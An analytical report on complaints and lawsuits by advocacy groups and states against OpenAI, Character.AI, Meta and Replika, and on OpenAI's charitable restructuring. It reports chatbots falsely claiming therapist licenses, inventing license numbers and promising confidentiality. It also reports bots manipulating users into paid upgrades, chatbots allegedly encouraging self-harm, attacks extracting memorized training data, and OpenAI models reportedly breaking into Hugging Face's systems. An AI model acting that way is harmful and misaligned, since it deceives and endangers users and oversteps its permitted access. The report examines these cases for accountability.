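| It complies with privacy laws around the world (no quotation) | People had no way to exercise all of their rights under those laws |
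| ChatGPT "sounds convincing, but it might give you incorrect or misleading information" | A general warning does not excuse releasing a product that misleads people |

The first allegation is by far the strongest. OpenAI made the claim repeatedly in a public help article, and researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities tested it in 2023. They found that cheap attacks could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, and EPIC pointed out that this text could include personal information. EPIC went too far when it concluded that ChatGPT can "directly access" its training dataset, since a model can repeat memorized text without looking it up. OpenAI could defend some of its wording on that basis, especially its statement that ChatGPT does not store training information "in a database." But an ordinary reader would probably take the article to mean that the model could not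 repeat someone's personal details, and the experiment is strong evidence against that.

The allegation about privacy rights is weaker because OpenAI had disclosed much of the problem. Its privacy policy stated that people "may have" certain rights and that it might be unable to correct errors because of the models' technical complexity. EPIC fairly complained that the form for removing personal data was open to residents of 35 countries but not the United States. This served Americans poorly, but EPIC did not quote a promise to offer them anything better. The fourth allegation repeats CAIDP's theory that false answers are themselves deceptive, and OpenAI's warnings weaken both.

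EPIC also missed a promising comparison in its own evidence. OpenAI had told users that people who build customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, would not have access to users' specific conversations. Elsewhere in the complaint, EPIC described a security executive's discovery that data submitted to one GPT, Doc Maker, went to an outside company's servers and that other users could access it. EPIC answered OpenAI's privacy claim with a general reference to data leaks and false outputs instead of citing this discovery.

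EPIC quoted OpenAI's claim to advance "safe and beneficial" AI but did not include the phrase among the statements it called deceptive. It objected that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dealt with "far-flung existential risks" while consumers faced errors and bias, but it did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the framework.

### The practices EPIC called unfair

EPIC called four practices unfair: indiscriminately scraping personal data from the web, retaining data widely, developing biased models, and failing to properly secure data or test accuracy. Unlike CAIDP, it worked through all three parts of the unfairness test.

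EPIC's evidence of injury was mostly risks, such as fraud and identity theft, but it also cited the March 2023 ChatGPT bug, which it said had exposed users' payment information. EPIC argued more convincingly that people could not avoid the harm. Someone who has never used ChatGPT cannot stop OpenAI from scraping a relative's post about them, has no good way to find out whether the company used it, and cannot have it removed from a trained model unless OpenAI retrains the model.

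EPIC's least convincing claim was that OpenAI had passed on no "noticeable benefits to consumers," which is hard to believe of a product that, by EPIC's own figure, about 180 million people used. EPIC made a better argument in the same sentence but did not develop it. It said that any benefits would remain if OpenAI were more careful in collecting data and testing its models.

To support the unfairness claim, EPIC listed four "established public policies": the OECD principles, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Biden's order only encouraged the FTC to consider using its powers "as it deems appropriate." Relying on it was also risky because EPIC filed the complaint a week before a presidential election. In January 2025, President Trump signed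 an order meant to remove barriers to American AI.

### Answering for what others build

EPIC's most ambitious argument concerned OpenAI's responsibility for other companies' products. Under the "means and instrumentalities" theory, a business violates Section 5 if it equips someone else to deceive the public, even if it never deals with the victims. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, issued in December 2025 in a case about the AI writing tool Rytr, lists three situations in which the theory may apply:

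- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on customers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to violate Section 5.

EPIC applied the theory to OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets other companies build its models into their own products, and to the GPT Store, where developers offer custom GPTs to the public. Developers had made more than three million custom GPTs by the time the store opened in January 2024. EPIC argued that OpenAI knew its models produced false and biased answers, supplied the models anyway, and did not check developers' security or usage policies. Developers could not repair the underlying model, so even a careful company might pass on the model's faults.

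This account of how errors spread is sensible, but it fits the three situations badly. EPIC did not allege that OpenAI wrote deceptive advertisements for developers, and an API with many honest uses is not inherently deceptive. OpenAI knows that its models make mistakes, but that is different from knowing that a particular developer will break the law. EPIC might have done best to compare a false answer from the model to deceptive sales material that an innocent shop passes on to its customers, but it did not.

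EPIC's examples also varied in relevance. It mentioned an airline chatbot that had misinformed a customer, but did not show that the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. The real-estate example was more relevant, since a 2023 report by the property company Redfin had found that people could prompt ChatGPT to filter housing listings in ways that violated the Fair Housing Act. However, that is evidence of discrimination more than deception.

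EPIC supported the theory with four FTC charging documents, which contain allegations rather than rulings. The FTC had lost one of those cases, against the marketing company Neora, 13 months before EPIC cited it. In its *Final Judgment* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas ordered that the FTC "take nothing on its claims." EPIC should have mentioned the loss, though it does not refute the theory.

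Still, EPIC had reason to think the FTC would be receptive. A month earlier, the agency had used the same theory against Rytr, alleging that its tool let customers generate fake reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson. After he became chairman, the FTC set aside the Rytr order because the original charges did not show that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews. Ferguson had argued that the theory would equally condemn makers of pencils and printers. That comparison is less apt for OpenAI, because its models can compose false statements themselves, but the FTC's decision makes EPIC's argument hard to sustain.

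### Remedies and response

EPIC asked the FTC to make OpenAI stop any unlawful data collection, test its models before and after release, submit to independent audits, and help developers with their own testing. It also asked the FTC to ban OpenAI from misrepresenting its models' accuracy. Its most drastic request was that OpenAI delete data and models that it had built from illegally collected information or deployed with an "impermissible risk" of harm. EPIC modeled several of these terms on the FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

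Neither the FTC nor OpenAI is known to have responded publicly to the complaint, and the political conditions for a response soon worsened. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* explains that the Trump administration's AI policy directed the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." The review covered the 2023 OpenAI investigation.

### How closely the quotations match the conduct

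EPIC's deception claim is more straightforward in the HireVue complaint than in the OpenAI one. EPIC quoted one sentence and compared it with one practice. HireVue advertised that practice, so the FTC would have needed only to decide what the sentence meant to a job applicant, not to uncover hidden facts.

Only the training-data allegation in the OpenAI complaint comes close to that precision. It may be stronger on the facts, because outside researchers had tested the technical claim, whereas the HireVue dispute was largely about a definition. The other allegations lack either a quoted promise or conduct that clearly contradicts one. They do not weaken the training-data allegation legally, since one material deception is enough to violate Section 5, but they make it harder to find in a 32-page document. The training-data allegation also best fits the current FTC's priorities. When the FTC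 set aside the Rytr order, it wrote that it would still hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do.

A company can often resolve a precise deception claim by rewording its statements, which limits what the group making the claim can achieve. HireVue could have told applicants plainly that software would analyze their faces, and OpenAI could have written that its models memorize some of their training text. Neither change would have stopped the face scoring or the web scraping. To challenge those practices, EPIC had to argue that they were unfair, which required showing substantial injury, and it had much less evidence for that.

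## Complaints about companion and therapy chatbots, 2025

In 2025, advocacy groups turned their attention to chatbots that people use as friends, partners or therapists, where a false statement can put the user's health at risk. In January, three groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, an app that sells AI companions. In June, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of consumer nonprofits, led a complaint about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Both services let anyone create a chatbot with its own name and personality and share it with other users.

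### Replika's advertisements

The Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the Replika complaint against Luka, the app's maker, on January 28, 2025. Encode said the complaint was based on Section 5's bans on deceptive and unfair practices. It paraphrased Replika's promise as "an always-available, professional girlfriend and therapist."

According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka's advertisements promised therapeutic and emotional benefits, such as help with loneliness and relationship problems, without clinical validation. Luka also advertised its app as a language teacher and financial coach. The groups alleged that the advertisements often misstated scientific research and that some contained testimonials from users who did not exist, with real people's social media handles added to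 make them look genuine.

These are conventional false-advertising allegations, and the FTC could have tested them fairly easily without deciding whether AI companions are good for people. A seller needs a reasonable basis for a health claim, so the agency could have asked Luka for its studies and compared them with the advertisements. It could have checked a testimonial by looking for the person who supposedly wrote it. Fake testimonials might have brought fines for a first violation, because an FTC rule against them took effect in October 2024.

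The groups also alleged that Luka designed Replika to make users emotionally dependent. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) describes two of their examples. In one, a bot sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and a user who clicks on it gets an offer to buy the premium version. In the other, bots suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. An unfairness claim about these sales tactics is plausible because users lose money.

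Emotional dependence alone is a harder basis for a claim. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional effects are ordinarily not enough to support one, and the research Chow cited found that such apps could help users as well as make them dependent. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also unlikely to be sympathetic. Four months earlier, he had written that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses."

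Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered criticism in 2024 by telling *The Washington Post*, "You just can't account for every single possible thing that people say in chat." That is a fair point about a bot's replies, but it does not excuse a false advertisement, which a company can check before publishing.

### Testing the therapist characters

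CFA dated its complaint June 10, 2025, but sent it on June 12, according to its press release, *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025). The 21 co-signers included EPIC, Public Citizen, a health workers' union and two of the three groups behind the Replika complaint. CFA and the co-signers addressed it to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C., so they depended much less on the FTC than CAIDP had.

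The complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), is mostly about what the characters told users. The most popular therapy character on Character.AI was labeled "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy) and had 46 million interactions. CFA tested that character, along with a popular therapy character on Meta's service and one it had made itself, and attached screenshots of the conversations.

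| Character | Reply about licenses | What CFA found |
|---|---|---|
| "Therapist" on Character.AI | It was a licensed counselor, but its code of ethics prevented it from giving a license number | CFA called this reason incorrect |
| "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI, which CFA made and described as unlicensed | It had a North Carolina license, number 5255 | The state's lookup tool showed no such license |
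| "Therapyy" on Meta's AI Studio | It had licenses in Washington, D.C., New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions | Its link for verifying them led to a page that did not exist |

Both popular characters also promised confidentiality. The one on Character.AI replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential," with an exception for subpoenas and other legal demands. The one on Meta's service described its chats as "completely confidential" and compliant with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. CFA compared these replies with the companies' privacy policies, which allowed the companies to use chats for purposes such as product development and marketing.

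CFA's best evidence came from a character it created itself. Both companies could argue that users create the characters, and Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. But CFA had described its character as unlicensed, and the model still generated a claim to be licensed, so the false claim came from Character.AI's software. The defense would be stronger for the label "I'm a licensed CBT therapist," which a user presumably typed. Even so, Character.AI itself promoted such characters. After CFA's testers stopped chatting, the company emailed them about ten different therapist characters, and it was still sending emails 18 days later.

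CFA accused the companies of deception, inadequate warnings and facilitating the unlicensed practice of medicine. It cited no state licensing statute, so each recipient had to apply its own law. Its least convincing allegation was that the companies had acted deceptively by violating their own terms of service. Character.AI's terms make users agree not to submit content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice," and Meta's forbid users to solicit professional advice. CFA could fairly complain that neither company enforced these rules against its users, but it is less clear that either had promised to enforce them.

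### Why a false license is easy to prove

To show that a chatbot is not "safe," a complainant first has to establish what the company meant by the word. It could mean safe for most adults, or safer than last year's version, and the evidence is probably inside the company. The FTC might also dismiss the word as puffery. A false claim to hold a license is much easier to disprove, because anyone can check whether a state board issued one. CFA's case was simpler still, because a chatbot cannot hold a therapist's license.

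A complainant could also easily show that the claim matters to users, because it is an express claim about health. CFA quoted a test in which a journalist told a Meta character that she was severely depressed and, before going further, asked whether it was a licensed therapist. It said yes and gave her a license number.

Many licensing laws prohibit unlicensed people from presenting themselves as doctors or therapists, so a state may not have to prove that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

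In a deception case, the companies' best defense would be that no reasonable adult believes a chatbot has been "working in therapy since 1999," as the Character.AI character put it. That argument is weaker for distressed or very young users, and it hardly applies to confidentiality, because someone who knows the therapist is a program can still believe the conversation is private.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

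Meta and Character.AI both pointed to their disclaimers when Texas began investigating them in August 2025. A Meta spokesperson told Texas Scorecard that the company clearly notified users that AI generated the answers, and added, "These AIs aren't licensed professionals." Character.AI's spokesperson said that every chat carried a notice that the characters were fictional. For characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names, the company added a warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

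The notices CFA saw were probably not enough. Meta told users only that AI generated the messages and that some might be "inaccurate or inappropriate," not that the therapist had no license. Character.AI's notice was better because it stated that the character was not a "real person or licensed professional," but it appeared in smaller type than the "licensed CBT therapist" label, disappeared after the first few messages and was missing from the emails. If a skeptical user asked the character directly, it would claim to be licensed, and a disclaimer seems unlikely to correct a false claim that the product keeps repeating.

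Neither notice covered confidentiality. A user who reads that the therapist is not a real person would still have to check the privacy policy to find out who can see the chat.

A more reliable fix would be for the chatbot to answer truthfully. CFA found that ChatGPT did not claim this kind of license or promise confidentiality. Meta changed its characters' replies about being licensed after the news site 404 Media investigated in April 2025, according to the site's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*. But CFA complained in June that it could find no controls on such claims at Meta or Character.AI. Character.AI still had the problem on May 5, 2026, when a "Medical professional" character told Smith (2026), a local news editor in Pennsylvania, that it was a "trained, licensed mental health professional."

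### The FTC's study

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders were for a Section 6(b) study, not an enforcement case. The FTC did not include Luka, the maker of Replika, although the Replika complaint was more than seven months old.

The questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covered much of what CFA had complained about. The agency asked what companies told users about characters "presented as licensed professionals," and how far a character's output depended on the company or on the user who created the character. It also asked about statements each company had "disseminated or caused to be disseminated," explicitly including those delivered through the chatbots themselves. This suggests the FTC was at least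 considering whether a chatbot's claims count as the company's own. That interpretation would greatly help CFA's case, but the FTC did not adopt it as a legal position by asking about it in a study.

The commissioners who explained their votes gave other reasons for the study. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. It cites the resulting lawsuit and press investigations of chatbots' sexual conversations with minors. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) also relies on press reports, and points to speeches from April and early June, before CFA filed. Neither statement mentions an advocacy group's complaint. CFA may have inspired the question about licensed professionals, but journalists had reported the same problem before CFA did.

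The FTC referred a case about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department on January 16, 2025, before either complaint was filed, as reported in EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025). The agency said it had reason to believe that Snap was violating the law or was about to, but gave no details.

Advocacy groups soon began citing the FTC's interest when they wrote to the agency. Truth in Advertising (2026) opened a March 2026 letter about Shapes, another platform for chatbot companions, by noting the agency's "focus" on AI systems that may mislead consumers or simulate human relationships. The FTC began a wider investigation of AI companies that summer.

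### Texas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Two months after CFA's complaint, Texas acted on almost the same allegations. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI on August 18. The office issued civil investigative demands to both companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies* (2025) quotes the office as writing that chatbots "have been shown to impersonate licensed mental health professionals, fabricate qualifications" and claim to offer private counseling.

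The office did not say there who had shown this. Texas officials had probably read CFA's complaint, since their announcement named the same two companies and made the same allegations about licenses and privacy. But the announcement also came four days after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information.

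Other state officials were more clearly responding to reports of harm to children. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to AI companies about protecting children. Afterward, the attorneys general of California and Delaware met with OpenAI and sent its board a separate letter. According to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*, that letter cited news reports linking chatbot conversations to recent suicides.

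Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders on January 8, 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) covers a less redacted version of the lawsuit, released in October. The state quoted conversations from 2025, some of them allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. One chatbot called a user a "whale." Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior and noted that the company had since added safety measures. The lawsuit depends much more on injury than CFA's complaint did. Florida later brought a case against OpenAI.

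Pennsylvania's lawsuit is the closest to what CFA had asked for. The Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies on May 1, 2026, after one of its employees opened an account and chatted with "Emilie," a character described as a "Doctor of psychiatry." Emilie claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania license, and gave a fake license number (Spotlight PA, 2026). CFA had used the same method a year earlier with the character it had created.

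CFA had also suggested the legal theory that Pennsylvania used. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the state relied on its Medical Practice Act, which prohibits anyone without a license from posing as a medical professional, and asked for an immediate order to stop the conduct. Under this theory, the state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt.

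Pennsylvania credited its own investigation and did not mention CFA. CFA's complaint had gone to licensing boards in every state, and the consumer-protection office of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, had signed it, so state officials may well have known about it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) welcomed the lawsuit, recalled its complaint and hoped "a long line of actions" would follow.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

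Several other states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, which signed both 2025 complaints, had helped bring that lawsuit. Its work in court therefore had a clearer effect on the states than either complaint. Character.AI settled several private lawsuits over self-harm and suicide early in 2026 (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026), but its talks with the states failed.

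Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that their investigations had found possible violations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), these included chatbots posing as licensed professionals and misrepresentations about the product's safety. The states wanted any buyer to remove characters that claimed to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, let users delete their data before a sale, and stop making misleading safety claims. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, but the states objected that a new owner could reverse this.

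A death had prompted the investigation, and the states used advocates' evidence in this notice. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that they quoted a therapist character's assurance, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The quote came from testing by CFA and the US PIRG Education Fund, a nonprofit that had not signed the 2025 complaint. The states also cited a Common Sense Media assessment that rated Character.AI an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers.

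The confidentiality claim had become a practical problem by then, because the company was selling its users' chats. Bankruptcy law provides for a privacy ombudsman when a company sells personal data that it had promised not to transfer. Bot Mutiny pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy made no such promise and permitted a transfer. This safeguard might therefore not help a user who had relied on the chatbot's claim.

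In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract omitted all nine of the states' conditions. Later that month, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. California Attorney General Bonta's office said in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) that the sale would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

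On December 2, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed three weeks earlier, had won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to maintaining the company's safety standards. The sale still faced a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

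## Petitions to attorneys general over OpenAI's charitable mission

State attorneys general supervise charities, so California and Delaware have a power over OpenAI that no state had over Character.AI. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, and a charity still controls the business. Beginning in January 2024, advocacy groups asked the two states to use that power, arguing that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of its mission to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit.

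### How charity law makes a mission enforceable

OpenAI's founding certificate stated that its technology "will benefit the public" and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. Under California law, a charity holds its assets in trust for its declared purposes. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that the attorney general can investigate a charity that strays from those purposes, demand documents and sworn testimony, and go to court.

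An attorney general using these powers examines whether the charity's directors are using its assets for its purpose, and does not have to show that OpenAI misled a consumer. That avoids most of the problems CAIDP and EPIC had at the FTC. A charity's directors also cannot simply change their minds about what its existing assets are for, as a company might about a voluntary promise. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI these are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

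The mission's vagueness weakens these petitions. The purpose clause in the 2015 certificate does not contain the word "safe." The commitment to safety comes mainly from the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and from later descriptions of the mission. If OpenAI releases a risky product, its directors can argue that people benefit from getting useful AI sooner.

Outsiders also depend on the attorney general to act. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked California to join his lawsuit against the company, and the state refused in April 2025. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the state saw no public benefit in the request and thought Musk wanted the charity's assets for his own purposes.

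### Public Citizen's letters

Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to California Attorney General Rob Bonta on January 9, 2024. The letter (Public Citizen, 2024) focused on November 2023, when the charity's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and directors who had reportedly voted to dismiss him left. Weissman suspected that investors and employees with money at stake had overruled the charity, but conceded that the facts were not completely clear.

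He asked Bonta to investigate whether to dissolve the charity and give the value of its assets to other charities working on AI ethics and safety. California had set a precedent when it made Blue Cross of California give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations after Blue Cross moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary.

The third letter, Weissman's *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, contained the evidence about safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on long-term safety, had resigned in May, and the company had disbanded the team. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's available computing power. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Weissman also cited Helen Toner, a former director,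 who said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

This evidence would be hard to use in a consumer-protection case, because few people choose a chatbot based on how much computing power its safety researchers get. It is much more relevant to whether a charity's directors are supervising its work. Toner's account is especially useful because directors cannot put safety first if they do not know what the company is doing. But it is one side of a bitter dispute, and Weissman was speculating when he suggested that management had kept ChatGPT from the board to avoid a delay. Leike's complaint shows that OpenAI's leaders and its safety researchers disagreed about priorities, but it does not prove that the charity had abandoned its mission.

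Public Citizen may have influenced California's decision to investigate. Bonta said in October 2025 that the investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would mean it began a few months after the first letter. But he described it as an investigation of OpenAI's restructuring plans, and Delaware said news of those plans prompted its own review, which began in October 2024.

### The petition by California organizations

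In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The new company would run OpenAI, and the charity would hold shares in it and fund work in areas such as health and education.

More than 50 California foundations, unions and other nonprofits petitioned Bonta on April 9, 2025, to sue OpenAI. They wanted him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and have them transferred to independent nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would require the attorney general to respond, unlike a complaint to the FTC.

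The petitioners mainly argued that OpenAI's charity was losing control of its for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI had moved its staff and technology into the subsidiary in 2019, and the petitioners considered this move lawful only because the charity's board controlled the subsidiary. They argued that the failed dismissal of Altman suggested this control was already weak, and that the new plan would end it altogether.

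The group's remedy concerned money more than safety. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the group did not oppose for-profit conversions in principle and wanted the assets "properly accounted for." A large payment to new foundations could have done a lot of good, but it would not have kept a charity in charge of OpenAI's models. The group's press release, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, put the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, which was a valuation of the whole company, including the investors' share.

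Later that month, another coalition, which included former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general. Its central demand, in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), was that they stop the charity from giving up control over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

OpenAI first replied to the California petition through a spokesperson, who said of the charity, "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work." On May 5, after talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Its lawyers then sent Bonta a 13-page rebuttal, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They argued that:

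- no conversion was planned, so there was nothing to halt;
- the charity had received a fair price for what it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation;
- charities may own businesses that also benefit investors and employees, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the maker of the Firefox browser.

The second and third points are serious answers to the claim that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets. The first is less fair to the petitioners. The lawyers called it a misconception that OpenAI planned to end the charity's control, but that was OpenAI's published plan when the groups filed their petition.

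The lawyers also wrote that the new company's directors would balance the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders. The attorneys general wanted more than that on safety. Their September 2025 letter to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots is the clearest official statement of the theory behind the petitions. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

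Public Citizen still wanted the states to reject the revised plan. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the group argued that if the states allowed the plan, OpenAI should at least pay the charity's proposed $100 billion stake to independent charities.

### The October 2025 agreements

The two states let the revised restructuring proceed in late October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion. California set out its conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, and Delaware attached very similar ones to a statement that it did not object. These are the main terms on safety:

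| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Directors' duties | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the charity's board, oversees how the company develops and releases models, and has an approval right over the company's safety and security actions |
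| Power to stop a release | The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Committee chair | The chair, initially the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the charity's board |
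| Reporting | The company publishes a progress report at least once a year, and its senior staff are available to meet California officials every quarter |

The rule on directors' duties is the most valuable of these, because it replaces the balancing that OpenAI's lawyers had described in May. However, the California agreement does not define "safety and security issues" precisely, bases some of the committee's powers on a 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published, and does not require OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework. An attorney general could cite a violation of the framework as evidence that directors had neglected the mission, but the violation would not automatically breach the agreement.

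Only the state and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement, so the petitioners cannot enforce it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Bonta made his approval conditional on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. He also reserved his other legal rights, which left California free to sue OpenAI later over its safety statements. Delaware's attorney general can enforce that state's conditions and the duties of the charity's directors.

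### The argument over the terms

Weissman thought the charity's control was still "illusory," telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. But Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said when she announced the terms that, after "a long and intensive negotiation," OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security." Bonta also said his office had secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI would prioritize safety.

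Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gave the states some credit, calling the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. But it considered the new structure weaker than OpenAI's previous one, in which the charity managed the whole business and the mission always came first. The coalition was most worried that nearly all the charity's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to overrule the company may also be running it. Other shareholders can also remove some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. The charity receives extra shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which could make it reluctant to delay a profitable model.

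Both sides are right, but they compare the outcome with different things. The attorneys general got much more than OpenAI first offered, and a duty that no consumer-protection complaint had come close to winning. But they let the charity give up powers it already had, and left its remaining powers largely with directors who also had duties to shareholders.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. His testimony is some evidence that the committee uses its powers, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the charity's control is illusory. However, the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why.

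Encode and another advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, checked OpenAI's compliance in September for Not For Private Gain (2026). They found no sign that the charity had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and OpenAI had not yet named the second separate director, with about a month left to do so. They also rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on directors' duties, mainly because its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A failure that serious gives the attorneys general good reason to ask what the directors were considering, though it does not prove that they were thinking about shareholders.

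### Subpoenas to critics

While the states were reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI demanded documents from some of the groups opposing it. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its legal fight with Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Encode received a subpoena from OpenAI in August 2025, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another personally. In an account reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin describes a sheriff's deputy arriving at dinnertime. OpenAI wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, then a pending bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told The Decoder that OpenAI had asked for all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. He said he would have gladly answered "man I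 wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him.

Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. Kwon said the company wanted to know whether its critics had coordinated with Musk and who was paying for their campaigns. He added that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on it.

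OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, who was suing it and ran a competitor. That reason does not easily explain why it also asked about SB 53 or demanded a small watchdog's contacts with journalists and lawmakers. Whatever OpenAI intended, such requests are expensive to answer and could discourage former employees from talking to a group that may later have to hand over their messages. Encode, which had three staff members, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) that this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

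### EyesOnOpenAI's later requests

The coalition EyesOnOpenAI has repeatedly asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI. Its May 2026 letter concerned a contract to buy computing equipment and services from the chip company Cerebras, which listed Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, director Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever among its investors. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and asked Bonta to obtain the relevant documents.

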